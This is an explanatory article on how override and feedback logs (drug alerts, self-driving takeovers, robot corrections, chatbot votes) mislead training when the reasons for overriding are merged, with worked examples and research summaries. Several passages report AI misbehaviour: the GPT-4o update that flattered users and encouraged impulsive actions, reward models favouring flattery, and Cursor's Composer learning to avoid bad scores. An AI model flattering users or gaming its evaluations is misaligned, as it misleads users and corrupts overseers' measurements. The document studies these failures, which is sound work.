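Aaron and colleagues also ranked the rules by how many of their comments contained words or punctuation that showed irritation. Of the top 20 rules, 16 had a fault, compared with about 12 expected from a random ranking. Ranking the rules by how often people commented did worse than chance, with faults in only eight of the top 20. Partners now emails all the comments daily to the staff who maintain the alerts.

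### Training software to hide alerts

Several teams have trained models to predict which alerts doctors will override, so that hospitals can remove those alerts. The simplest label is whether the doctor dismissed the alert. This label doesn't distinguish a justified override from one by a tired doctor who never read the warning.

Doctors would override 782 of every 1,000 kidney alerts. A model that always predicted an override would be right 78% of the time, and a hospital that trusted it would switch off all the kidney alerts. If the reviewers' sample is representative, about 552 of those 782 overrides would be inappropriate, so the hospital would lose many warnings that doctors should have followed.

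Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used dismissals more cautiously, according to VUMC News' *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024). They trained a model on two years of responses to alerts, used it to suggest changes to the alert rules, and compared the suggestions with best practice and with changes staff had made by hand. Of 1,727 suggestions, 96 passed this check, and these would have removed 9.3% of alerts. Human review matters here because most of the suggestions failed. But the reduction in alerts doesn't show whether any patient would have missed an important warning.

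Evidence from hospitals that use such models is scarce. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) identified ten studies of AI methods for improving drug alerts. Some of these studies predicted prescribing errors instead of doctors' responses. Only two of the ten had put their alerts into practice, and none had tested a model on outside data.

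A more ambitious proposal tries to account for why clinicians override. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, work at Altitude, a company whose software recommends treatments for chronic diseases. They sort overrides into five types:

- **Context:** the clinician knows something about the patient that the software doesn't.
- **Judgment:** the clinician has the same information but disagrees.
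- **Workflow:** the clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools to act.
- **Protocol:** a local rule takes priority.
- **Capability:** the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

Judgment overrides train the reward model directly, while workflow overrides, which are mostly for convenience, are left out. This separation is sensible, but clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the software has to infer the type. Dismissing an alert without reading it doesn't fit any of the five types.

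Singh and colleagues particularly want to avoid "suppression bias", in which software stops making a correct recommendation because many clinicians lack the skill to follow it. They give each clinician a skill score κ between 0 and 1, and use

P(clinician prefers own action) = σ(β · [R(own action) − R(recommendation)]), with β = β₀ + β₁ · κ

R is the value of an action, and a higher β gives a clinician's choices more influence. Suppose that 70 clinicians with a κ of 0.2 override a correct recommendation and 30 with a κ of 1 accept it. The proposed training rule uses β both to weight each response and to calculate its probability, so a response shifts an undecided model in proportion to β². If β₀ and β₁ are both 1, the acceptances outweigh the overrides by 120 to 101. If β₁ is only 0.5, the overrides outweigh the acceptances by 85 to 68, and the software learns to stop making the recommendation.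 Singh and colleagues describe their method as robust to suppression bias by construction, but in this example the result depends on the value the designers choose for β₁.

An expert who keeps noticing the reward model's mistakes could also get a low skill score, because the software estimates skill from how well the current model predicts a clinician's choices. Singh and colleagues recognize that this is circular and propose checking the finished model against patients' outcomes. That check would need to account for how sick patients already were, because doctors may override more often for sicker patients. Singh and colleagues haven't yet published results.

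They also point out that doctors can't override a hidden recommendation, so the software gets no further evidence that hiding it was a mistake. Override rates would fall and the system would appear to be improving. They suggest occasionally showing some hidden recommendations again and comparing the software's advice with medical guidelines.

Other researchers avoid using doctors' responses as the label. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that training on these responses may perpetuate poor decisions, and instead uses evidence that the patient has already taken the drug safely. *Using machine learning to predict pharmaceutical interventions during medication prescription review* (2025) predicts when a pharmacist will intervene. Pharmacists can miss problems too, but an intervention at least shows that a pharmacist thought the prescription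 needed attention.

Hospitals can also reduce alerts without learning from overrides. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* describes a randomized trial in nine intensive care units, where the software showed drug interaction alerts only for combinations considered high-risk. Patients received 12% fewer of those combinations. This is better evidence than a fall in the number of alerts because it measures which drugs patients received.

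## What goes wrong when the reasons are merged

The seven kinds of log differ in who explains an override, and in what it means when nobody overrides.

| Log | Who gives the reason | When | Is an answer forced? | What a non-override may mean | Main use of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's reports | The company | Up to a year later | Yes, by law | Nothing specific, as it only adds to the mileage | Regulation |
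| Tesla's menu | The driver | After the takeover | Yes | The driver was content, distracted or protecting a streak | Not explained by Tesla |
| Robot takeovers | Nobody (the designers assume one) | Before training | No | The robot did well, or its fault wasn't worth correcting | Training the robot |
| Code suggestions | Usually nobody | – | No | The code was good, or its flaws went unnoticed | Training the model and timing its suggestions |
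| Coding agents | The user in a message, or a model afterwards | During or after the work | No | The user approved, perhaps without reading | Measuring agents and training some of them |
| Chatbot answers | Usually nobody, though a reply may explain | After the answer | No | The answer was good enough, or the user gave up | Training, mostly in research |
| Drug alerts | The prescriber, from a list | At the override | Often | The prescriber cancelled the order, perhaps to re-enter it later | Revising or hiding alerts |

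Tesla drivers and prescribers often have to give a reason at about the time they act, and some give false ones. The clearest examples of logs used for training, which come from robots, code editors and chatbots, usually contain no reason. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a typical log. Every 0.2 seconds, the software stores what the robot observed, the action it chose, the human's action if there was one, and a yes or no for whether the human had taken over. A system trained on this log gets the same "yes" whether the human took over for safety, preference or convenience.

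### Counting takeovers can favour the more dangerous car

A hypothetical company tests two versions of a self-driving car on turns across oncoming traffic. The cautious version waits for large gaps, and its drivers take over 10 times in every 100 turns, always out of impatience. The assertive version accepts small gaps, and its drivers take over 4 times in every 100 turns, always to avoid a collision.

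If the company only counts takeovers, the assertive car scores better. The company could instead assign a penalty of 1 to a takeover from impatience and 100 to one that avoids a collision.

| | Takeovers per 100 turns | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious car | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Assertive car | 4 | 100 | 400 |

The cautious car now has a much lower total. The exact weights hardly matter, because its total is lower whenever a near-collision is more than 2.5 times as bad as a moment of impatience. The recorded reasons don't have to be very accurate either. If reviewers confused the two reasons in 20% of cases, the cautious car would still have the lower total, at 208 to about 321.

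Some training methods count takeovers this way, including RLIF, the method behind the moon lander that avoided the ground. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) subtracts a fixed penalty at the moment a human takes over, assuming that people intervene only when the car is behaving badly. It adds this penalty to an ordinary driving reward, which could punish collisions separately. But a driver who takes over in time prevents the collision, so the car may receive no larger penalty for a near miss than for a takeover made out of impatience.

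The penalty can also affect behaviour that nobody objected to. Pronovost and colleagues point out that a policy with no interventions must avoid any action that makes a later intervention certain, even if the action itself is acceptable. A car trained this way might take long detours to avoid the turns that make its drivers impatient.

### Why preference learning ignores how much is at stake

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses a similar problem in training on preference pairs. It calls anything that affects a person's judgment but isn't available to the model learning from it "hidden context". The reason for an override is hidden context whenever the log omits it. The paper proves that, with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count.

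The Borda count, named after a voting rule, is an option's average chance of beating the options in the data:

BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ p(a beats c)

The sum covers all n options, and an option counts as beating itself half the time. A narrow win and a win that prevents a disaster count equally.

The proof starts from the way the model learns. Standard training gives each option a score u and predicts that a beats c with probability σ(u(a) − u(c)), where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the scores until no small change would improve the predictions. At that point, every option a satisfies

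Σ σ(u(a) − u(c)) = Σ p(a beats c)

In other words, the model predicts the right total number of wins for each option. Suppose a has a higher Borda count than b, but its score is no higher. The model would then predict that a does no better than b against any opponent, so a's predicted total couldn't be higher than b's. But a's actual total is higher, so the equation can't hold for both options. The option with the higher Borda count must therefore have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any score.

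To see the consequences, suppose people compare two chatbot answers, A and B. In 90% of the comparisons, the person judges by taste and finds B better by 1 unit. In the other 10%, the person judges by safety and finds A better by 100 units, because B contains a dangerous dose. Everyone picks the answer they find better, so B wins 90% of the time. The results are

model's preference for B = u(B) − u(A) = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

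average advantage of A = 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1

The model scores B above A, although A is much better on average. Its scores would be the same if the dangerous dose were a million units worse instead of 100. A is better on average once safety judgments make up more than about 1% of the data (1/101), but the model scores A higher only when they make up more than half. Safety corrections are probably a minority in most override logs, so many logs are likely to fall between these two thresholds.

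Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with an option A that is worth 0 to everyone. Suppose option B is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. If B were instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, its average would be −1. B wins half of the comparisons in both cases, so the data look the same whether B is better or worse than A on average.

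The ranking can be wrong even when, in every pair, most people prefer the option with the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options.

| Option | Value to people | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 60%, 0 to 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 to 90%, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 to everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Option a beats both b and c 60% of the time, but b comes first because it beats c 90% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to choose the head-to-head winner among the known flaws of Borda-like methods. Without c in the data, a would come first. The ranking of two ways of driving could therefore depend on whether the log also compares them with a third that hardly anyone wants.

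A good compromise can also rank too low. In an example from *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), the strategy with the highest total value is not the best for any question, and the Borda count ranks it below a strategy with a lower total.

Real people are less consistent than the judges in these examples, which helps a little. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that people pick the better option more reliably when the difference is larger, so the data contains some information about how much is at stake. If people chose between the two chatbot answers this way, with β at 1, those judging by taste would pick B only 73% of the time. B's overall share would fall from 90% to 66%, but the model would still rank B higher.

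Gölz and colleagues measure the damage as distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained model. A distortion of 10 means that people get a tenth of the benefit they could have had. With utilities between 0 and 1, Gölz and colleagues find the following worst cases for large β.

| Method | If training can change the model freely | If the model must stay close to the original |
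|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about β and a multiple of β² | At least exponential in β |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |

Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. No method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 if each person supplies only one comparison. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much an ordinary chatbot loses. But developers normally keep the model close to the original, which is where RLHF's guarantee is weakest.

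### Evidence from chatbot votes and ratings

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied what merging does to real reward models, using a public dataset in which people had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Judgments used in training | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt |
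|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, merged | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The merged model recognized helpful answers almost as well as the model trained only on helpfulness, but it preferred the harmful answer nearly seven times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness. About half of the judgments concerned harm, so a log with fewer safety corrections might produce a worse result.

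The researchers had to change the dataset to study this effect. In the original, most prompts in the harmlessness part tried to provoke harmful behaviour, while most in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests, so a merged model could infer from the prompt which standard to apply. The researchers removed this clue by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The table therefore shows the effect of merging when the reason can't be inferred from the prompt.

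Merging can also leave one group with no policy that suits it. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which one group wanted an agent to reach its goal through the top door and another wanted it to use the bottom door. Many policies were trained on the merged preferences with a standard method, but one group was left without any that suited it. In another simulation, some people wanted a robot arm to move safely and others wanted it to move fast. The standard method served both groups less well than a method designed to find a policy for each.

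Votes from real users show a similar conflict. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied seven datasets, including votes from LMArena, where visitors compare two models' answers. The researchers used software to find recurring differences between the paired answers and a language model to describe each one. They then estimated how each difference affected an answer's chance of winning, after accounting for length.

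On LMArena, refusing the user's request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, more than any other feature. The researchers read the clearest examples and found answers that had correctly refused toxic requests, often losing to unsafe answers. Other voters may have objected to the refusal of a harmless question, but the vote is the same in both cases. In the dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, by contrast, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Developers who combine the two datasets therefore train the model on contradictory preferences.

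Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on the LMArena votes and tested it on a standard set of safety questions. It chose the right answer only 8.9% of the time, while random guessing would have scored 25%. They then reversed the 1,000 votes in which this pattern was strongest and trained the model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in mathematics, instruction following or other skills. The corrected model still failed more than half of the safety questions, but the experiment is strong evidence that a fairly small number of votes caused much of the original model's poor safety performance.

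A merged signal also contributed to a well-known failure in a deployed product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up can mean that an answer was correct or that it was pleasant to hear, and OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes, including some to the model's memory and training data, together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

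OpenAI also tested the new model using the same kind of feedback it had used in training, so the test was unlikely to reveal that the feedback was misleading. Before the release, it gave the model to a small number of users and compared the results using measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, which looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because users seemed to like it.

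A reward model can predict users' reactions accurately and still measure the wrong thing. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to predict when users would give an answer a "Love" reaction. Across ten updates to a chatbot, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rate of real reactions. The paper nevertheless warns against using the model's score alone, because the score mainly captures a positive tone.

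### Silent drivers and frequent overriders

Missing overrides can distort a log as much as overrides whose reasons are merged. A driver who doesn't take over may approve of the car's behaviour, be distracted or, as in the model by Korkmaz and Bıyık, think the fault isn't worth the effort of intervening. People can miss even obvious dangers. For example, testers refused only 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands from a coding agent.

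Logs also contain far more silence than overrides. A robot that stores an entry every 0.2 seconds produces 3,000 entries in ten minutes. If its supervisor takes over for three seconds, only 15 of them contain a human action. A developer who treats silence as approval adds the other 2,985 as examples of good behaviour, without knowing whether the supervisor was watching.

Suppose the hypothetical assertive car makes eight dangerous turns in every 100, and its drivers notice and correct four. If they come to trust the car and notice only two, takeovers fall by half although the car is no safer. Recording the correct reason for each remaining takeover wouldn't reveal that the danger is unchanged. The recorded penalty would fall from 400 to 200, and six dangerous turns would count as approved.

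The takeover rate can also fall because drivers stop using the system. Suppose half of the assertive car's drivers are nervous and take over six times in every 100 turns, while the rest take over twice, for an average of four. If the nervous drivers leave, the average falls to two, and the company may think its software has improved.

Among the people who stay, those who override most have the most influence. Suppose 10 of 100 drivers are impatient and take over 20 times a month, while the other 90 take over once. The impatient drivers would supply 200 of the 290 takeovers, or 69%, and a model trained on these takeovers would mostly learn what those 10 people want. Similarly, a few of the Porsche drivers made most of the interventions to slow down later. Gölz and colleagues assume for simplicity that everyone supplies the same number of comparisons, so their limits on the damage don't directly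 apply to such logs.

The developer could give every driver the same total weight, which would reduce the impatient group's share to 10%. But someone who passes a badly marked school crossing every day may have good reason to take over 20 times a month, and equal weights would reduce the influence of those safety corrections too. Frequent overriders can be impatient, careful or exposed to more danger, and a count of their takeovers doesn't show which.

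People may also learn to exploit the system. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count can give people an incentive to misreport their preferences. A driver who wants a faster car could take over more often than necessary, or choose "Critical" for every slow turn.

### How training changes the next log

Training a system on overrides changes its behavior, which changes the overrides people make next. Suppose the company with the two hypothetical cars starts with equal numbers of each, notices that the assertive car has fewer takeovers, and installs that car's software in the whole fleet.

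| | Takeovers per 200 turns | Made to avoid a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each car | 14 | 4 |
| All assertive | 8 | 8 |

Total takeovers fall by 43% while near-collisions double. The new log also contains no turns by the cautious car, so the company can't use it to find out that the old software was safer. Cursor's Composer similarly changed its own record when it learned to avoid bad scores.

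Sometimes the change is helpful, as in *Q-OIL*, where the bonus for human actions fades as takeovers become rarer. But corrections from early in training can become outdated. When the researchers compared these corrections with what the fully trained robot would do in the same situations, the robot's actions were at least as good. The human and the robot often did the task in different ways, so a robot that had to copy every old correction might switch between the two.

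As a product improves, a larger share of judgments can also depend on taste. *The State of HUMAINE*, by the research recruitment firm Prolific, analyses 50,769 votes collected up to June 2026. The voters, from the UK and US, had each talked to two anonymous chatbots and picked a winner. The share of contests decided by surface qualities such as length or flattery had risen from 6.6% towards 9%. Prolific attributes this to closer competition, since people have little else to judge when two answers are equally useful. Rejections of CodeRabbit's reviews shifted in a similar way. Merged feedback may therefore become a worse guide to faults as a product gets better.

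### When merging does little harm

Merging the reasons matters much less when they all support the same correction. If a car stops in the middle of a junction for no reason, the stop is dangerous, wrong and annoying, so training against it helps whatever the driver's motive for overriding was. The model may also be able to infer the reason from the situation, as it could from the prompts in the original helpfulness and harmlessness data. If the car's sensors detect an approaching lorry, the model has some evidence of why the driver braked, but it has none if the sensors missed the lorry.

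Random variation is also fairly harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by their average utility if the hidden context independently adds the same kind of random noise to every option. Accidental takeovers are similarly harmless when comparing simple counts. If drivers of both hypothetical cars switched the automation off by mistake twice in every 100 turns, the counts would rise from 10 and 4 to 12 and 6, and the difference would stay the same. Impatience can distort the comparison because the cautious car causes more of it.

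Ignoring how strongly people feel can be useful. If a developer let users score the severity of each fault, someone who gave a slow turn a score of a million could outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count limits those people's influence, but it equally limits the weight given to a real emergency.

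The best case for merging the reasons comes from Prolific. In its data, more effective answers that won without the help of length or flattery were about 2.5 times as common as less effective answers that won with it. When Prolific ranked the 51 models again after removing the estimated effects of flattery, length and unjustified confidence, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. For a company that only wants to know which chatbot people find most useful, separating the reasons may not be worth the expense.

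Training can exploit a bias that is small enough to barely affect a ranking. In the merged votes, a one-standard-deviation advantage in flattery multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.33, but by only 1.12 after Prolific allowed for each model's overall strength. A reward model trained on the merged votes could therefore learn an exaggerated reward for flattery. Prolific attributes the difference to weak models that happen to flatter. This is puzzling, because models that flatter and lose should make flattery look less rewarding. The exact figures may also be unreliable, because language models scored the flattery.

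The high correlation also doesn't show that merging is harmless when safety is involved. Movva and colleagues recalculated the LMArena ranking after reversing votes that favoured unsafe answers over refusals, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 rating points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Prolific's correction changed little because the models that relied on flattery were already near the bottom, but on LMArena some of the strongest models had been losing votes for refusing harmful requests.

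## Ways to separate the reasons

A company can separate the reasons for overrides by asking people why they stepped in, working out what would have happened if they hadn't, or inferring the reason from timing and context. Once it has reasons for some overrides, it can correct the totals for known errors and train on each kind of judgment separately. These methods fail in different cases, so a careful company would combine several of them.

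### Asking the person

The simplest method is to ask for a reason after each override and store the answer, along with when and how the person gave it. The designer has to decide whether to ask immediately or later, whether to accept "no reason", and whether to offer a menu or let people answer in their own words.

In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) tested optional written explanations. Forty people watched pairs of videos of a robot moving among three humans towards a goal, and chose the video they preferred or "none". After each choice, half of the participants also saw a text box asking them to explain why. The chosen video stayed on the screen so that they didn't have to rely on memory.

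Participants chose "none" 13.75% of the time, or in about 110 of 800 comparisons. A form that forced a choice would probably have turned these into nearly random preferences. When people in the second group had a preference, they explained it 61.44% of the time, far more often than the prescribers explained dismissing drug alerts. But the people in this group were paid for their time, had the video in front of them and weren't treating a patient or driving a car.

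The language model GPT-4 then classified each explanation as being about the robot's speed, its distance from people or its distance from the goal. It matched a human labeller 85.71% of the time on this, and 77.14% of the time on whether the comment was favourable. These percentages equal 30 and 27 out of 35, so the check may have covered only 35 explanations. The model most often misclassified comments about speed. That would be a serious weakness in an override log, where a comment about speed could concern either danger or delay.

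The explanations still improved the robot. With them, its reward settled just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 when the researchers trained it on the same number of preferences alone. When they used only the comments about safety, the robot kept further away from people.

These were comparisons of videos, so nobody has shown that the same approach works for overrides. A reasonable version for drivers would accept an optional voice note at the time of the override. Once the car is parked, it would show a short clip of the override and a menu that includes "no reason" and allows several answers. The clip should help drivers who have forgotten why they took over, but it could also lead them to invent a better reason than the one they had.

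### Replaying the override in simulation

A driver who gives an honest reason may still be wrong about the danger. To check, a company can simulate what the car would have done without the takeover. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo does this:

1. Start the simulated car with the real car's position, speed and acceleration at the disengagement, and run the same version of the driving software on the recorded sensor data.
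2. Check whether the simulated car's path overlaps the recorded path of any other road user.
3. If it does, replace that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
4. If the two still touch, estimate how severe the collision would be from the speeds, the angle and the type of road user.

The third step is necessary because other people's movements were recorded after the takeover. In one of Schwall and colleagues' examples, a car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and takes over to keep up speed. In the replay, the car slows, so the recorded vehicle behind appears to drive into it. A real driver would probably have braked. Without the third step, an override that only saved time would look as though it had prevented a crash.

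Schwall and colleagues applied the method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators. In more than 99.9% of disengagements, the simulated car made no contact with another road user. It made contact in 27 disengagements, and in two others a real collision would have been worse if the operator hadn't taken over. Five of these 29 simulated contacts would probably have set off an airbag.

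These figures imply that Waymo's operators disengaged more than 27,000 times, or at least once every 226 miles on average. This supports the companies' argument in California that in most disengagements, if all are counted, nobody would have crashed. But Schwall and colleagues count only contacts, although Waymo also looks for near misses in its replays. Near misses are serious hazards too, so the number of safety corrections was probably higher.

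The results also depend on assumptions about how other people behave. In one simulated replay, a vehicle was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, so the vehicle hit the stationary Waymo car at 29 mph. An alert driver might have swerved. Schwall and colleagues describe such simulations as "informative, but not definitive", and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) rejects simulation alone as a basis for deciding that a car is ready.

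As with DRARL, the cyclist at 08:14:07 would be a particular problem because the car's sensors may have missed them. The simulation would then leave the cyclist out and the replay would show a harmless drive, so someone also has to watch the video.

### Newer replays

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt takeovers from production cars in three Chinese cities as three-dimensional scenes. The software generates new camera and laser images as the simulated car moves, so the driving model's input reflects its own actions. The model already in use on the cars passed 70.87% of the scenes by producing a valid path without hitting a road user, an obstacle or a kerb.

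| | Waymo | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers replayed | All those in 6.1 million miles | 587 difficult scenes |
| Other road users react to the car | Yes, if the paths overlap | No |
| Replays without a collision or other failure | Over 99.9% | 70.87% |

The gap is weak evidence about which cars were safer. Ren and colleagues chose difficult scenes, and the traffic in their tests replays recorded movements, so some of the failures may be collisions that a real driver would have avoided. Neither figure measures the share of unnecessary takeovers, because a car can pass both tests and still miss its turn or frighten its passengers.

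Ren and colleagues also used the takeovers for training. They generated alternative paths for the seconds before each takeover, including the driver's own correction moved up to 2.5 seconds earlier. They replaced the recorded path only when a scoring model rated an alternative clearly higher. This raised the pass rate to 81.60%, compared with 75.30% for copying the recorded driving. But the scoring model was trained to treat the six seconds before every takeover as undesirable, so it would still penalize good driving when the driver took over out of impatience.

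Another option is a world model, which generates video of what would happen after a given action. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, show why this can go wrong. The usual method estimates

P(outcome | events before the action, alternative action)

but a replay of a particular takeover needs

P(outcome | events before and after the action, alternative action)

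The first formula leaves out what happened next, so a world model given only the video up to 08:14:07 has no basis for including a cyclist who swerves out at 08:14:08.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 186 cases in a driving simulator, where they could rerun the same second of traffic with a different action. They scored each generated video from 0, if it resembled a run in which the event never happened, to 1, if it matched the true result. Two world models averaged between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on the model and the measure. The scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70 when they carried over footage of what had really happened, but each case covered only one second, with traffic that didn't react.

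### Classifying overrides from video

People can also judge an override by watching it. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) studied 25 trainees who drove cars in Las Vegas from a remote control station. A safety driver sat in each car and could take over. The study used video to classify 183 of the safety drivers' interventions by what the remote driver had done wrong.

| What the remote driver did | Share of interventions |
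|---|---|
| Was "impatient" with other road users or obstacles | 37.7% |
| Drifted out of the lane | 22.4% |
| Braked too late for a sign or signal | 19.1% |
| Misjudged a light that was turning red | 7.7% |
| Other | 13.1% |

Someone reusing the data could easily misread the largest category, "Impatient". It describes the remote driver, whom the safety driver was correcting, and doesn't mean that the safety driver took over to save time.

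The trainees also announced what they were about to do. In 25 of the 27 late-braking cases involving the least experienced trainees, the trainee had called out the sign or light but hadn't braked enough. A silent video wouldn't have shown whether the trainee had noticed it. A log of what an automated car had detected could provide similar evidence.

This study can't show how often people override without good reason, because Hans and Adamy kept only interventions that followed an error by the remote driver. They also did not determine whether these errors would have led to danger. Video review is also slow. At two minutes per clip, one person would need about 550 hours to review the 16,446 takeovers that Wang and Zhou collected.

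### Inferring the reason from timing and context

When a person gives no reason for stepping in, the timing may offer a clue. Two studies used corrections from the shape-sorting robot experiment to test how much timing reveals.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* tried to work out which hole the person wanted the robot to use. The researchers first trained a model to predict when people would step in, based on seven features of the robot's movement, such as how directly it was heading for the goal. They then applied the model in reverse:

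P(goal | time of correction) ∝ P(time of correction | goal)

If the robot was moving straight towards the red hole and the person stopped it early, the red hole probably wasn't the right one. The researchers combined this estimate with where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first pushed it. For corrections made before the last tenth of the movement, the combined estimate was better than either source alone. When they included the latest corrections, it was worse than the estimate from position alone. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, because they usually did so close to the correct hole.

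Wang used 876 of the corrections to test two kinds of preference pairs together. The usual kind ranks the person's movement above the robot's plan, and the other kind comes from the run-up to a correction. Using both worked well for predicting corrections and identifying the goal, including with people whose data wasn't used in training. Shuffling the order of the estimated values made predictions worse for five of the six models, so the pattern leading up to a correction carries information.

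Neither study distinguishes overrides made for safety from those made to save time. The data doesn't record why people intervened, and participants had little reason to worry about safety or speed. A misplaced block endangered nobody, and the researchers promised a bonus for successful placements rather than fast ones. A direct test would use identical robot movements, put a fragile object in the way for some participants and pay others for speed. If a model could predict a participant's group from timing alone, timing might help to classify overrides.

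In driving, context can separate the reasons for some takeovers. Wang and Zhou measured looming, which is a car's closing speed on the vehicle ahead divided by the gap between them. They used drivers' braking after takeovers to estimate how much looming a human driver would have allowed. The odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher for every 0.01 per second of looming above that level.

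At 08:14:07, the gap was 25 metres. If the vehicle ahead was moving at the same speed, looming was zero, which suggests that a driver who braked because of the gap simply disliked it. If the vehicle ahead was 5 metres per second slower, looming was 5/25 = 0.2 per second, and the cars would have met in five seconds. Looming therefore shows whether the gap was closing, but not whether the driver disliked the gap or was late, and it wouldn't reveal a cyclist whom the sensors had missed.

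Models that use context can also be weakest where accuracy matters most. In a test from *BATON* (2026), a collection of real driving data, a model caught 79% of the takeovers in which drivers took back only the steering, but 30% of those in which they took back both steering and speed, which are the most relevant to safety. A single score for all takeovers would hide this difference. Once a company has trained a model, running it takes little compute, so the company can easily apply it to millions of takeovers that nobody has checked.

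### Correcting the totals for known errors

If a company knows how often people give false reasons, it can correct its totals. In the Tesla example, it would subtract the 5% of takeovers that drivers tagged Critical at random, then divide by the 80% of answers that were truthful:

true share = (0.09 − 0.05)/0.8 = 5%

Epidemiologists correct disease counts from imperfect tests in much the same way.

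The answer depends heavily on the estimated error rate. With the same 9% of tags, the results are

| Assumed share of random answers | Estimated share truly critical |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 2.1% |

A company that guessed the error rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more. To measure it, reviewers need to check a random sample of recordings, including takeovers that drivers didn't tag as Critical. They can then estimate s, the share of critical takeovers that received the tag, and f, the share of other takeovers that received it. The correction becomes

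true share = (share tagged − f)/(s − f)

This version also works when false answers aren't spread evenly over the options. In the example, s is 0.85 and f is 0.05, which again gives 5%.

Estimating how many critical takeovers the tag misses requires the most auditing. Suppose the company has 10,000 takeovers, 900 of them tagged Critical, and audits 200 with the tag and 200 without it. The first group should contain about 94 critical takeovers, enough for a good estimate. The second should contain only one or two, and each would represent about 45 takeovers in the full log. The company would need to audit many more untagged takeovers, perhaps concentrating on those with hard braking.

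The auditors make mistakes too. People disagree about some recordings, and the labels a language model gave SWE-chat often differed from the human labels. Using a model as the auditor would add the model's errors to the correction.

Even a perfect correction gives only the total, which is enough to judge whether a new version is safer. For training, the company could treat each tag as having a 47% chance of being right, or have people check the tagged recordings. Checking a small, well-chosen set may be worthwhile, since reversing only 1,000 chatbot votes greatly improved the safety of one reward model.

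### Training on safety separately

Accurate reasons are of little use if training merges them again. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) introduced an influential way to keep two of them separate in chatbots. For each pair of answers, annotators judged separately which was more helpful and which was less harmful. They also marked each answer as safe or unsafe.

The researchers trained a reward model R on the judgments of helpfulness and a cost model C on the judgments of harm. The safe and unsafe labels give the cost model a zero point, so that a positive cost means a harmful answer. A preference pair alone can't provide this, because the better of two answers may still be dangerous. The researchers then trained the chatbot to

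maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E is the average over the chatbot's answers and d is the highest average cost that the developer will accept. To enforce the limit, the training algorithm maximizes

E[R] − λ · (E[C] − d)

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that changes during training. It rises while the average cost is above the limit, so harm counts for more, and falls when the cost is below it. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the chatbot more helpful than the original.

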